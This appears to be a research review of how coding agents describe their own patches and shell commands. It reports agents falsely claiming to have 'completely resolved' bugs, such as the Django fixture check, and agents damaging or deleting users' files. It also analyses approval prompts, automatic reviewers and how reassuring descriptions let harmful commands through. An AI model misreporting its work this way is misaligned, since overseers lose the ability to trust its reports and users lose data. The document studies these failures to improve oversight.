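The option "Explanation insufficient to answer" distinguishes omissions from wrong answers. Most failures on questions about the intent of the whole program were omissions. Agents were usually right when they described what the program was supposed to do, but sometimes they described only what they had changed. Their explanations nearly always gave the reader enough information to choose an answer about the effect on the whole program, and most failures on those questions were wrong answers.

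Readers were wrong about the intended behavior of a single function much more often than about that of the whole program. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents tend to misjudge what the developers wanted from the function. But the question is about the first point where the developers' version behaves differently, which may be an incidental step in their solution. An agent that fixed the bug correctly in another way would have no reason to describe that step. The developers' patch is also not the only standard of a good repair. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers accepted only 68% of the benchmark's own reference patches. They may have objected to style as much as to behavior, but their decisions show that a project's developers sometimes disagree about what they want.

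For patches that did not work, the reader model predicted in 79.30% of cases that the test would pass once the patch was in place.

That figure covers only failed patches, so it doesn't mean that four in five explanations are false. If the agents fixed three-quarters of the bugs, about 20% of all explanations would have led the reader to expect a pass that didn't happen. The agents didn't necessarily admit failure in the other 20.70% of failed cases, since the reader may have found the explanation insufficient or expected a failure for some other reason. The figure also counts predictions by GPT-5-mini rather than statements by the agents, and a reader can expect a patch to work even if the agent never said it would.

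The wording of the prompt, which begins "An AI agent fixed a bug in a code repository", may have encouraged that expectation. This wording was not enough to make the reader predict anything when the explanation was blank, but it might have been when the explanation described the edits without making any claim about the result. Repeating the experiment with "tried to fix" in place of "fixed" would show how much of the 79.30% comes from the agents' own words.

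Someone deciding whether to accept a patch needs to know how much a confident explanation should raise their trust in it. This also depends on how often readers predicted a pass for patches that did work. The paper does not report that rate separately, but assuming it is 100% gives an upper limit. If 75 of 100 patches work, the reader would then predict a pass for all 75 and for about 20 of the 25 failures. A predicted pass would mean a 79% chance that the patch works, only slightly more than the 75% chance before anyone read the explanation.

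### A repair to the wrong check

One of the failed patches was for Django, a framework for building websites. Its `loaddata` command fills a database from prepared files, which it looks for in a standard folder, `app_dir`, and in any extra folders the user lists in `fixture_dirs`. If `fixture_dirs` also includes the standard folder, Django should stop with an `ImproperlyConfigured` error.

The check for this mistake compared `app_dir`, a string, with the entries in the list. But users can also write the entries as `Path` objects, Python's type for file locations. A string and a `Path` aren't equal in Python, even when both refer to the same folder, so the check missed the mistake. The developers fixed the check by converting every entry to a string before the comparison.

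The agent left this comparison unchanged and instead rewrote a different check just above it, which catches a folder that appears twice within `fixture_dirs`. The bug report's title referred to undetected "duplicates", a word that fits both checks and may have led the agent to the wrong one.

The agent wrote that it had "completely resolved" the issue with a robust solution. It reported that 59 out of 59 tests had passed, including two new ones, and that the program now detected duplicates when a folder was listed both as text and as a `Path` object. Much of this could be true, and the patch probably does catch those duplicates. But the claim to have completely resolved the issue is false, and a checker that compared each sentence with the patch might well have accepted the rest of the explanation.

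The reader model failed at least three of the four questions. It could not tell from the explanation what the program should do, because the agent had written only that the program now handled duplicates properly. It then predicted that the test would pass and that the patch would change the function's return value. Both predictions were wrong because the patch does not affect the case the test checks.

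The error in a second example is harder to detect by reading. Pylint, a program that looks for problems in Python code, has a setting called `min-similarity-lines`, and users expected a value of 0 to switch off its search for duplicated code. Lingxi added two lines that end a method early when the value is 0 or less, and wrote that this fixed the issue completely. The patch looks sensible and fits the explanation, but the tests that reproduce the bug never run the edited method. This differs from the phantom changes that Gong and colleagues found in pull requests, because Lingxi did make the change it described. To notice the error, a developer would have to know which methods Pylint calls in this situation, which neither the explanation nor the patch shows.

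One mistaken belief may produce both a faulty patch and the agent's explanation of it. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traced defects in agents' patches to false claims in the agents' step-by-step reasoning. It found such a link for at least one defect in two-thirds of the failing patches. When an agent received a correction of a key false claim before submitting its patch, it repaired the related defect in 89.0% of cases, with a median revision of 13 lines. Such a correction requires someone to have already found the false claim. Still, the results suggest that an agent asked to describe its patch again, without new evidence, would often repeat the same mistake in other words.

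### Auditing explanations by running tests

Pan and colleagues therefore built a second agent, ExplanationAuditAgent, to look for new evidence. It receives the bug report, the patch and the explanation, and works as follows:

1. It writes tests of what the first agent claimed.
2. It runs each test on the program before and after the patch and compares the results.
3. If necessary, it traces the chain of calls that leads to a function, which can show whether the program uses the edited code at all.
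4. If the results contradict the explanation, it revises the text and describes the conflicting evidence. If they agree, it adds a note on how it confirmed the claims.

This approach turns statements into tests, as the document testing of Kang and colleagues does. It also compares the patched program with the unpatched one to tell whether the patch caused the result.

In the Django case, the auditor reproduced the bug on the patched program. It added an "important caveat" that Django would still not raise the error if the list contained a `Path` equal to `app_dir`. With the caveat added, the reader answered both questions about the whole program correctly. A hurried person might do less well if the claim that the issue was completely resolved still appeared above the caveat.

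Auditing raised the scores of all five agents, by 10.9% on average. It cost about $0.05 per explanation, so checking one explanation for each agent and bug, 1,485 in all, would cost about $74. The gains were largest on questions about the whole program. Scores on questions about intent rose because the auditor had to work out what the program should do before testing it, and wrote that down. Auditing helped less with claims about single functions, because its tests show the program's inputs and outputs but not which value inside a function changed first.

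The gain in score probably overstates the gain for a human reader, because the benchmark's questions are about what happens to a test before and after the patch, which is exactly what the auditor finds out. To see whether the auditor's additions were more widely useful, Pan and colleagues read 60 audited explanations and classified the new information. Behavior before and after the patch made up 46%, notes on which code had stayed the same 26%, and unusual cases 5%. The auditor had also added example values in 17% of cases. Developers would want most of this, though the largest category is also the one that most directly helps with the benchmark's questions. The sample came from mini-SWE-agent and trae-agent, which had the two lowest initial scores and gained the most. Some of their improvement must have come from supplying an explanation where there had been hardly any. GPT-5-mini was also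 both auditor and reader, so the auditor may have written in a way that suits that model.

The paper doesn't report how much auditing reduced the 79.30% figure. The size of that reduction would be the most useful number for someone deciding whether to use auditing.

An auditor that writes its own tests can also be wrong. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that such tests can reveal unusual cases but do harm when the agent builds a mistaken assumption into them. The agent that repaired the wrong check in Django had written two new tests, and both passed. If an auditor misunderstood the bug report in the same way, its passing tests would make a false explanation more convincing. This risk is lower if the auditor starts from a fresh reading of the report, but an ambiguous word such as "duplicates" could mislead both agents.

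*AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) expresses its explanations as symbolic conditions on a program's inputs, outputs and internal state. Its experiments examined whether these conditions could help filter out incorrect patches. Because software can evaluate the conditions, they leave less room for vague assurances than prose does, but they are also harder for people to read.

### How well a model stands in for a human reader

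All of these results depend on GPT-5-mini drawing roughly the same conclusions as a person would. Two researchers independently answered 40 randomly chosen questions, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the human answers and the model's was 0.7. If each of five options were equally common, that would mean they agreed on about 76% of the questions. With only 40 questions, the true kappa could plausibly be from about 0.5 to nearly 0.9. The sample covered all four types of question, so it contained too few of any one type to show how well the model matches people on the predictions behind the 79.30%.

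A lost point doesn't always mean the explanation was bad, as one of the human disagreements shows. An agent had explained that Matplotlib, a plotting library, caused warnings by storing numbers too large for their type. Both researchers expected the test to pass after the patch, but they disagreed about where the unpatched program would fail. One expected the failure where the library stored the numbers, and the other expected it later, where the test checked for warnings. The third researcher agreed with the second. A reader that made the first researcher's mistake would get the whole question wrong, even if it had correctly understood the agent's explanation of the repair. The 79.30% figure avoids this problem because it counts only the prediction for the patched program.

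Pan and colleagues chose a fairly weak model as the reader because a stronger one might answer without relying on the explanation. An even smaller model, GPT-5-nano, put the five agents in the same order. That supports the ranking, but two related models could both tend to accept claims of success, and the paper doesn't report whether GPT-5-nano was misled as often. A developer may also be more suspicious than either model, especially after seeing an agent claim success too early a few times. On the other hand, the two researchers who answered the questions had the test or the function in front of them and a reason to read closely, which a developer with many patches to review may not have.

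The five agents are also no longer new, since all were on the leaderboard by February 2026. Commercial tools whose full working records aren't public were ineligible. Agents with newer models should fix more bugs, which would reduce the number of false claims of success. But the share of failures that agents present as successes could stay the same or even rise, because the remaining bugs are likely to be the ones where a wrong fix looks most convincing.

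## Side effects left out of descriptions of shell commands

A coding agent's patch changes a program's text, and a developer can reject it before anyone runs the program. Agents also write shell commands, which act on the computer as soon as they run. A shell is a program that carries out typed instructions. Bash is the most common one on Linux, and PowerShell comes with Windows. A command usually begins with a program's name, followed by options that adjust what the program does and by the files or folders it should work on. In `rm -r old`, the program `rm` deletes files, `-r` makes it delete folders along with their contents, and `old` is the folder to delete.

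Many functions exist to calculate a value, and their side effects are incidental, but side effects are often the purpose of a shell command. People run `mkdir`, `mv` and `chmod` only for their side effects, and these commands normally print nothing when they succeed. Achalla and Kumar (2025), in *NaSh*, point out that people often use shells to change things outside any program, such as the file system, and that such changes are hard to reason about and test. People therefore run a command, inspect the result and revert it if necessary, which fails when the command has destroyed something.

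### A true description of a command that deletes files

Rsync is a widely used program for copying files. A website's developers might publish a new version of the site like this:

```bash
rsync -a --delete build/ deploy/
```

A model might describe the command as "copies the build to the deploy folder". Here is what it could do to four files:

| File | In `build` | In `deploy` before | In `deploy` afterwards |
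|---|---|---|---|
| `index.html` | New version | Old version | New version |
| `style.css` | Present | Absent | Present |
| `settings.ini` | Absent | Present | Deleted |
| `uploads/photo.jpg` | Absent | Present | Deleted |

The description is true, but it omits what `--delete` does. With that option, rsync permanently deletes every file in `deploy` that isn't in `build`, in this case the site's settings and a photograph that a visitor uploaded. If an earlier step had failed and left `build` empty, the same command would empty `deploy`.

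The developers may well want the deletion, since pages they have dropped would otherwise stay on the site. Whether the deletion does harm depends on what is in `deploy`, which the command doesn't show and the description gives readers no reason to check.

The description also leaves out that rsync replaces the old `index.html`, even if someone has edited that copy since the last build, and that `-a` copies permissions and modification times. A better description need not be much longer: "Makes the deploy folder match the build, replacing changed files and deleting everything the build does not contain."

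### Effects that a description should cover

A program that imitates a terminal has to keep track of whatever a command can change, or its later output will contradict its earlier output. The instructions for a simulator in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) list the working directory (the folder in which commands run), environment variables (named values that programs can read), the file system, and background or suspended processes. Someone deciding whether to run a command also needs to know about network traffic, permissions and settings. In each of these invented examples, the description can be true and still leave out an effect:

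| Effect | Command | Description | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files written | `sort names.txt > list.txt` | Sorts the names and saves them | Replaces anything already in `list.txt` |
| Files removed | `rsync -a --delete build/ deploy/` | Copies the build to the deploy folder | Deletes files that are only in `deploy` |
| Network traffic | `docker run app` | Starts the app in a container | Downloads the app first if the computer has no copy |
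| Permissions | `chmod -R 777 site/` | Gives the web server access to the site | Lets every account on the computer change the files |
| Settings | `git config --global user.name Ana` | Sets the author's name for commits | Applies to all of the user's projects, not just this one |
| Processes | `pkill node` | Stops the development server | Also stops other programs with "node" in their names |

A description should also make clear which effects are irreversible. For example, a user can reset an author's name that a command has changed, but needs a backup to restore a lost photograph.

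Public reports of damage give some idea of which side effects matter most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports of AI agents misusing file systems, of which 207 described actual damage or a demonstrated attack. Unwanted writing, such as overwriting or emptying a file, accounted for 44% of these, deletion for 39% and the exposure of secrets for 17%. Where the outcome was known, 23% ended in permanent loss and another 17% in partial loss. Shell commands caused 65% of the damage.

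These percentages aren't accident rates, because people are more likely to report dramatic losses. The collection also can't show how file damage compares with other harm, such as harm to running processes. But it suggests that overwriting deserves as much attention as deletion. Overwriting may also be easier to leave out of a description, since verbs like "save" and "copy" can mean either creating a new file or replacing an existing one.

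The exposed secrets show a gap in the table. Reading a password changes nothing on the computer, so it isn't a side effect in the usual sense, but nobody can undo the disclosure once the password has reached someone else. A description should therefore include any data that the command reads and sends elsewhere.

Some effects depend on details that are easy to overlook. In *Bash-Commenter*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn about the difference between `rm -rf "$VAR"` and `rm -rf $VAR`. If the variable contains `old photos`, the command with quotation marks deletes one folder of that name, while the command without them deletes two items, `old` and `photos`. Other effects come from files that the command uses. `make` builds a program by following instructions in another file, and Zhong and colleagues imagine a build in which one of those instructions leaks and corrupts the user's private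 key. A model given only `make` can't describe that effect, but its description could note that the effects depend on a file that wasn't provided.

### Measuring what a description leaves out

The description "copies the build to the deploy folder" is true of the command with or without `--delete`, so counting false statements does not catch the omission. Some of GPT-4's summaries were similarly too abstract to reveal an edit to the code. To catch such omissions, a researcher has to check the description against a list of the command's effects.

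A fixed checklist is the easiest way to measure how often descriptions omit side effects. For each command, an annotator records which kinds of side effect occur and whether the description mentions them. This gives a separate omission rate for each kind, such as deletions or network traffic. A checklist makes results from different models easy to compare, but it can be too coarse. The description "may remove temporary files" would count as mentioning deletion even if the command also removes the user's photographs.

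Alternatively, experts can list the effects of each command individually. The score is then the description's recall:

recall = effects on the experts' list that the description mentions / all effects on the list

For the rsync command, an expert might list four effects: copying new files, replacing changed ones, deleting destination files that have no counterpart in the source, and preserving permissions and times. The original description mentions one of the four, so its recall is 0.25. The longer version mentions three, so its recall is 0.75, but a description that left out only the deletion would score the same. An evaluation should therefore report a separate figure for destructive effects alongside average recall. Annotators also need a rule for words that only imply an effect. An experienced administrator would take "mirrors the build" to include deletion, but a beginner might not.

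#### Recording the effects in a sandbox

Experts can overlook effects too, and nobody can list what a hidden build script does without reading it. A researcher can instead run the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system, and compare the files before and after. Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, can list all of a command's changes to files and holds them back until the user accepts them. In one of their illustrations, the list after a build shows an edited source file, a new program and a deleted private key. The description "builds the program" would omit the deletion.

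Such recordings include only the changes that the monitoring tracks. Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens (2026), in *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, tested 22 models on the opposite task, writing a Bash command from an English request. They found that an earlier benchmark, InterCode, tracked changes only in certain folders and missed changes of ownership and permissions even there. Another group's method, which compared whole containers, also missed some changes to files. Jacobs and colleagues extended the monitoring to more of the system and more kinds of change, but did not ask models to explain commands.

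A recording of a command's effects in a sandbox shows only what happened in one situation. If `deploy` contains no extra files, `--delete` deletes nothing, and a description that omits the deletion will seem complete. The researcher therefore has to put something in the sandbox for each option to act on. Comparing files before and after won't show that a command read a password or sent it over the network, so the sandbox has to log those actions separately. A build may change hundreds of files that a good description would cover in a phrase, so somebody still has to judge whether the description covers them.

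### Studies of models that explain shell commands

*RACONTEUR* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes a model trained to explain Bash and PowerShell commands to security analysts, who have to decide whether a suspicious command is part of an attack. The model is based on ChatGLM2-6B, a small open model, and it describes each step of a command and the attacker's likely aim. The data came from collections of attack commands and ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 wrote the reference explanations from documentation and notes on each command. The researchers kept 5% of the 254,000 samples, about 12,700, for testing, and four computer scientists checked and corrected 200 of these.

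The main scores measure overlap with the reference explanations. In a further test, GPT-3.5 used the explanations to classify each command as malicious or harmless. The table shows ROUGE-L scores on the 200 checked samples and the classification results.

| Model that wrote the explanations | ROUGE-L | Classification accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACONTEUR | 53.3 | 81.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.9 | 72.8% | 62.6% |
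| GPT-4 | 36.9 | 70.8% | 59.8% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 34.9 | 66.7% | 47.1% |

The overlap scores partly measure how much an explanation sounds like GPT-3.5, because GPT-3.5 drafted the references. It scored nine points higher than GPT-4. But when 52 computing students rated the explanations, GPT-3.5 did relatively poorly, which Deng and colleagues attribute to its very short answers. GPT-4 did slightly better than RACONTEUR on harmless commands.

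The classification test comes closer to measuring omissions, because an explanation that leaves out the dangerous part of a command will probably mislead the reader model. With RACONTEUR's explanations, GPT-3.5 still missed about a fifth of the malicious commands, but the result doesn't show whether the explanations were incomplete, wrong or misread. RACONTEUR also learned to point out malicious intent, which gives the reader model a hint. Most importantly for ordinary use, the test can miss omissions when a command isn't malicious. A reader who saw only "copies the build to the deploy folder" would correctly classify the rsync command as harmless in intent without learning about the deletion.

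Deng and colleagues infer from lower ROUGE scores on malicious commands that the other models had left out expected information, but they didn't count omissions, and different wording would lower the scores too. The students rated "comprehensiveness", meaning whether an explanation helped them understand the command's details. But someone who doesn't know what an option does can't notice that the explanation skips it, and about a third of the students described themselves as beginners.

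#### Ratings of completeness

The study by Yu and colleagues is the only one found that both had experts rate completeness and counted omissions among the errors. Its 24 raters, who had more than five years' experience with Bash, graded descriptions from 1 to 4 on how well they covered all the key elements of a command or script. The raters did not know which model had written each description.

| Model | Material | Graded 1 or 2 | Graded 4 |
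|---|---|---|---|
| BASHEXPLAINER | 200 single-line commands | 43.5% | 15% |
| HBCom | 200 single-line commands | 35.5% | 18% |
| Bash-Commenter | 200 single-line commands | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 longer scripts | 31% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 longer scripts | 31% | 26% |
| Bash-Commenter | 100 longer scripts | 29% | 29% |

BASHEXPLAINER and HBCom are older systems built for this task, and Bash-Commenter is the researchers' own model, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On the longer scripts, the three models are too close to rank. Nearly a third of the descriptions by GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025, had noticeable gaps. There seem to be no comparable figures for newer models.

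The grades for correctness were almost the same. GPT-4.1 also got a 1 or 2 on 31% of the scripts, and Claude on 34%. Perhaps models leave things out about as often as they get things wrong, or perhaps raters who disliked a description marked it down on both scales.

An analysis of 100 faulty descriptions by Bash-Commenter separates the two kinds of error better. Two experts gave each description a single main fault:

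| Main fault | Single-line commands | Longer scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Left out what an option does | 38% | 18% |
| Left out other crucial details | 16% | 34% |
| Misunderstood what the command does | 24% | 28% |
| Invented a function | 8% | 6% |
| Too general | 10% | 12% |
| Poor language | 4% | 2% |

Omissions were the main fault in just over half of the descriptions, compared with about a third for misunderstandings and inventions combined. The true proportion of omissions may be higher, because the researchers chose descriptions with low grades for correctness, and one like the rsync example might have got a high grade. The sample supposedly contains 50 descriptions of single-line commands and 50 of scripts, all graded 1 or 2 for correctness, but the published grades include only 41 such descriptions for single-line commands and 27 for scripts.

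Omitting an option is also different from omitting a side effect. One of GPT-4.1's descriptions left out `-print0` and `-0`, which make a command handle file names with spaces safely. That omission matters more to someone rewriting the command than to someone about to run it. A description that leaves out the `-v` in `grep -v error` can be false, because the option makes `grep` show the lines that don't contain "error". The study doesn't report how many of the omissions concerned deleted files, network traffic or anything else on the checklist.

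The automatic scores in this study could even be higher for descriptions that omit effects. The human-written references for the single-line commands come from an existing dataset and average only 12 words or symbols, so a description that listed every effect would share a smaller part of its text with them. On these commands, GPT-4.1 had a BLEU score of 2.67, compared with 33.40 for Bash-Commenter, although Yu and colleagues called one of GPT-4.1's descriptions "complete but verbose".

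Their training method could become a better test. They changed one element of a command, for example by removing an option or swapping `head` for `tail`, had another model describe both versions, and trained Bash-Commenter to prefer the description of the original. A researcher could make the same edits and check whether a model's description changes, as in the mutation experiments. For the rsync command, the two versions would differ only in `--delete`, and identical descriptions would show the omission.

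### Missing and invented information in bug-report summaries

The closest study to count both omissions and fabrications under a single scheme covers bug reports rather than code. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 summarize 80 Mozilla bug reports. Each summary had sections for the steps to reproduce the bug, the actual behavior and the expected behavior. Three of the researchers labelled the results as supported, incomplete or fabricated, with a kappa of 0.85. They report that 47.9% lacked information and 12.3% contained fabrications.

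The paper's abstract presents these as percentages of 80 summaries, but neither works out to a whole number of summaries. Elsewhere, the paper says that over 60% of "summary segments" were incomplete or fabricated, which is the sum of the two figures. The percentages would fit 230 and 59 out of 480 segments, the total if every report had a three-part summary at each of the two lengths the researchers used. Other totals would also fit, and the paper doesn't give one. Whatever the total, the share of whole summaries with something missing could be quite different from 47.9%.

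Omissions were about four times as common as fabrications, probably in part because of the instructions. The model had to avoid inventing anything, write "Not specified" where the report lacked information, and stay within a limit of either 90 or 180 tokens (words or parts of words). A model that meets these requirements will leave things out. One-line descriptions of commands have similar constraints, so omissions may well outnumber false statements there too, but not necessarily by four to one.

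Nirujan and colleagues also trained models to detect errors they had planted in summaries. The best model correctly identified 95.4% of the additions but only 38.3% of the removals. Omissions should be easier to find in a description of a shell command, because a command is much shorter than a bug report. But the missing fact may appear only in the manual's entry for an option or in a script that the command runs.

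## How far to trust a model's description of a command awaiting approval

A coding agent can usually run some commands on its own but needs a person's approval for others. OpenAI's agent Codex (not the older model of the same name) asks before it edits files outside the project's folder or runs a command that needs the network. Anthropic's Claude Code can run commands that only read files, such as `ls` and `grep`, without asking. The commands that reach a person are therefore more likely than most to change something or send data elsewhere. The person sees the command, perhaps with a sentence about it, and may have many more requests to review.

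### Who writes the description

The agent may write the description of a command together with the command itself, the program may send the command back to the same model afterwards for a description, or a different model may describe it. An agent describing its own command has the user's request and the files it has read as context. The same model prompted afterwards may get only the text of the command. A different model may not share the agent's mistakes, but it may have just as little context.

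Claude Code's approval prompt puts a short description above the exact command. In Anthropic's example, the description is "Run the test suite" and the command is `npm test`. Claude probably writes the description when it proposes the command, although Anthropic doesn't specify this in its account of the prompt. The example has no key for requesting a longer explanation.

Codex gives a reason for a command instead of a description of it. According to OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, an outside analysis of the code, an approval request includes the command, the folder it will run in and an optional reason. The code in *Removed experimental "command risk assessment" feature*, a change from December 2025, shows that Codex uses the agent's own justification if nothing else supplies a reason. An agent might truthfully write that it needs network access to install a package, but not mention that the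 package runs its own script during installation.

When the code editor Cursor pauses for approval of a shell command, it gives the reason for the pause but doesn't explain the command. In the forum thread *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user complained of having to look up each part of a long command and guess whether the whole did what was intended. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff agreed that the approval card doesn't help much with such commands and suggested pasting the command into a separate chat, but didn't promise to add an explanation.

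Codex has twice had a feature that asked the agent's own model to explain a command. *Shell Command Explanation Option* (Moon, 2025) added the choice "Explain this command" to the approval menu in April 2025. Moon argued that using the same model would keep the explanations consistent in quality and style. The option was part of an early version of Codex written in TypeScript. In August, *remove the TypeScript code from the repository* (Bolin, 2025) deleted most of that version, apparently including the option.

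That October, Traut's *Added model summary and risk assessment for commands that violate sandbox policy* introduced an experimental successor for commands that the sandbox had blocked. The feature prompted the model for a summary and a risk level in a new conversation, so that earlier messages could not influence the answer. In its final form, the model received the command, the folder, the operating system and the sandbox's rules, and had 15 seconds to return one sentence and a rating of low, medium or high. The model had no tools, so it could not open a script that the command would run. *Commit graph* (2025), a list of changes to Codex, shows that Traut removed the feature on December 10 after a "lukewarm reception during internal testing". The note on its removal includes no accuracy figures.

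Claude Code has a feature called "You should know" that also questions the same model again, though it isn't tied to approvals. According to Anthropic's *interactive mode*, the feature rereads the conversation from time to time and shows a short note if it finds something the user may have missed. It is off by default.

Both companies also use a separate reviewer, but mainly to make the decision for the person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Anthropic's *permission modes* lists this as the normal starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions, though users can switch back to approving actions themselves. OpenAI's *Auto-review* is an optional equivalent for Codex, in which a second Codex agent allows or denies each request and gives reasons. The reviewer can be the same model as the agent. Claude Code's classifier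 normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, which may also be running the agent, and sometimes falls back to whatever model the agent uses.

A person who approves commands by hand in these products therefore usually sees either a sentence written by the agent itself or no description of the command's effects.

### When the command and its description share a mistake

An agent has some advantages in describing its own command. It has the command's intended purpose to work from, whereas many of the models in earlier experiments had to infer a program's purpose from its code. Commands are also short, and manuals explain most of their options. GPT-4's summaries reflected far more of the edits made to single functions than of those made to larger programs, so a single line should be easier still. Shortness doesn't help if the line only starts something else, as with `python cleanup.py`, where everything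 the command does is in another file.

The difficulty is that an agent can misunderstand the command it has written. Take this one:

```bash
find build -delete -name '*.tmp'
```

`find` works through its instructions from left to right. Here it reaches `-delete` before it checks any file's name, so it deletes everything in `build` and then the folder itself. If `-delete` came last, it would delete only files whose names end in `.tmp`. An agent that thought the order didn't matter could write this command and describe it as "Deletes temporary files from the build folder". The description would be false, even though it accurately states what the agent meant to do.

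A mistake like this makes both the command harmful and the description reassuring, so the average accuracy of an agent's descriptions can be misleading. If an agent describes 1,000 commands and gets 40 wrong, its accuracy is 96%. But if ten of the commands are harmful and eight of the wrong descriptions are of those ten, the agent has misdescribed 80% of the harmful commands.

Mistaken beliefs about the computer have the same effect. Suppose an agent thinks the folder `data` holds only files it generated earlier, and proposes `rm -r data` with the description "Removes the generated data". If the folder also holds the only copy of someone's measurements, the description is dangerously wrong, even though the agent understands the command.

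Asking the same model again in a new conversation could help with either example, but not reliably. The new conversation leaves out the agent's belief about `data`, but a model that sees only `rm -r data` can't tell what is in the folder either. The model might correct its mistake about `find` if that was a slip, but it will probably repeat the mistake if it has learned the rule wrongly. GPT-3 did poorly at checking its own comments, which is a reason for caution. Another is that GPT-4 tends to describe the usual version of an altered algorithm, and the `find` command similarly has all the parts of a familiar command in an unusual order.

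Using a different model helps only where its mistakes differ from the first model's. When Haroon and colleagues had models from several companies write tests for edited programs, the models made the same kind of error, so choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

The risk levels in Traut's experimental feature partly avoided the problem. The instructions gave deleting or overwriting data as examples of high risk, so a model that misread the order in the `find` command should still have rated it high. But it should also have rated the correct version high, so the warning may make a person look again but doesn't show which version is wrong.

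### The risk left after a reassuring description

The size of the remaining risk depends on how common harmful commands are and how often their descriptions hide the harm. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of the risk from any real agent. Assume that one command in 100 is harmful and that harmless commands always get a reassuring description. If *m* is the miss rate for harmful commands, then:

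risk after a reassuring description = 0.01m / (0.99 + 0.01m)

The table applies this to 10,000 commands, using two rates. GPT-5.2's summaries missed 14.7% of edits, and a reader model expected 79.3% of failed patches to pass.

| Miss rate | Harmful commands that sound harmless | All commands that sound harmless | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 15 | 9,915 | 0.15% |
| 79.3% | 79 | 9,979 | 0.8% |
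| 100% | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

A reassuring description cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.14% at the lower miss rate, but only to 0.8% at the higher one, which is little better than having no description.

The share of harmful commands matters just as much. If it were one in 1,000, all three risks would be about a tenth as large. The figure of one in 100 has some indirect support. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which denied seven, or about 1% of the actions it reviewed. However, a denial doesn't prove that an action was harmful, and the reviewer may have approved some harmful actions.

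The assumption about harmless commands is generous. If descriptions made 5% of them sound dangerous, then at the lower miss rate, the risk that a command described as safe is harmful would hardly change. But only about one in seven commands described as dangerous would be harmful, and people who keep finding false alarms may stop checking.

#### Why neither rate carries over to commands

The 14.7% comes from short programming exercises in which an edit usually broke a familiar algorithm. The person judging the summaries could compare descriptions of the original and edited versions, which nobody approving a command can do. A one-line command should be easier to describe than most of those programs, but its effects depend on the files and machines it acts on, whereas the exercises contained nearly everything that determined their behavior.

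The 79.3% figure concerns whether a patch repaired a bug, which can be impossible to tell without running the program. Many destructive commands are easier to recognize because their text contains a word such as `rm` or `--delete`. The figure also depends on a reader model whose instructions called the bug "fixed". Still, it is the closer comparison in one respect, because it covers only cases in which the agent had already made a mistake, and an agent that considers a harmful command harmless has also made one.

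The true miss rate for harmful commands could therefore be outside the range between the two rates. Neither rate, nor any other rate for honest errors, would apply to a model that was deliberately deceiving its user.

### How small risks add up

A risk of 0.15% sounds acceptable for a single command, but people who work with agents approve many. If each approval carries the same independent risk *e*, the chance of allowing at least one harmful command in *n* approvals is:

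1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Approvals | Miss rate 14.7% | Miss rate 79.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 14% | 55% |
| 500 | 52% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 77% | over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, the chance passes 50% after about 470 approvals at the lower miss rate and after 87 at the higher one. "Harmful" here ranges from damage to a file that the user can restore in a minute to the loss of a database, so the chance of a disaster is lower.

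Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Running the same safe test command 200 times doesn't create 200 separate risks, but an agent that misunderstands `find` may write several harmful commands in one afternoon. For a given average risk, this clustering makes users less likely to allow at least one harmful command, but makes those who allow one more likely to allow others.

The number *n* should count commands rather than clicks, because one click can permit many commands. In Claude Code, the prompt for `npm test` also offers "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any further text, so this option permits every later command that begins with `npm test`. The description above the prompt covers only the command the agent has just proposed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had permitted every command beginning with `python`,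 which lets the agent run any Python program.

Automatic review reduces the number of decisions a person makes. In OpenAI's snapshot, approving everything by hand would have meant 720 interruptions, compared with three under automatic review. If each manual approval had a 0.15% chance of letting a harmful command through, there would be a 66% chance of at least one in 720 approvals. But the automatic reviewer can also miss harmful commands, so risk doesn't fall in proportion to interruptions.

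### Whether a person would notice the error

So far, the calculation assumes that people believe every reassuring description. A person who also reads the command may notice that the two don't match. If people notice a share *d* of the misleading descriptions, the effective miss rate falls from *m* to:

m × (1 − d)

If people noticed half of them, the risks of 0.15% and 0.8% would fall to about 0.07% and 0.4%.

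The experiments behind the two miss rates don't give a value for *d*. In Khatib and colleagues' study, the researchers knew that someone had edited the program and were looking for the difference. Pan and colleagues mainly used a model as the reader. Nobody in either study had to decide whether to let something run. Deng and colleagues asked students about explanations of shell commands but collected only ratings.

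Trębacz and colleagues say that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because of lack of expertise, fatigue or both, but they don't measure how often this happens. They ran their reviewer on requests that users had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% could be harmful actions that people let through, or harmless ones that the reviewer wrongly refused. The researchers don't report how many were of each kind, so the figure doesn't give a rate of human error. The users were also OpenAI staff, who probably know more about agents than most people.

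The rules that permit all `python` commands show that some people would rather not be asked for approval, but not how carefully they read the requests they still get.

To measure *d*, researchers could ask developers to approve or refuse a series of commands, where a few of the descriptions omit or misstate a harmful effect. A second group would see the same commands without descriptions. If the second group refused more of the harmful commands, the descriptions would be leading people to allow commands they would otherwise have questioned, an effect that ratings of explanations can't detect.

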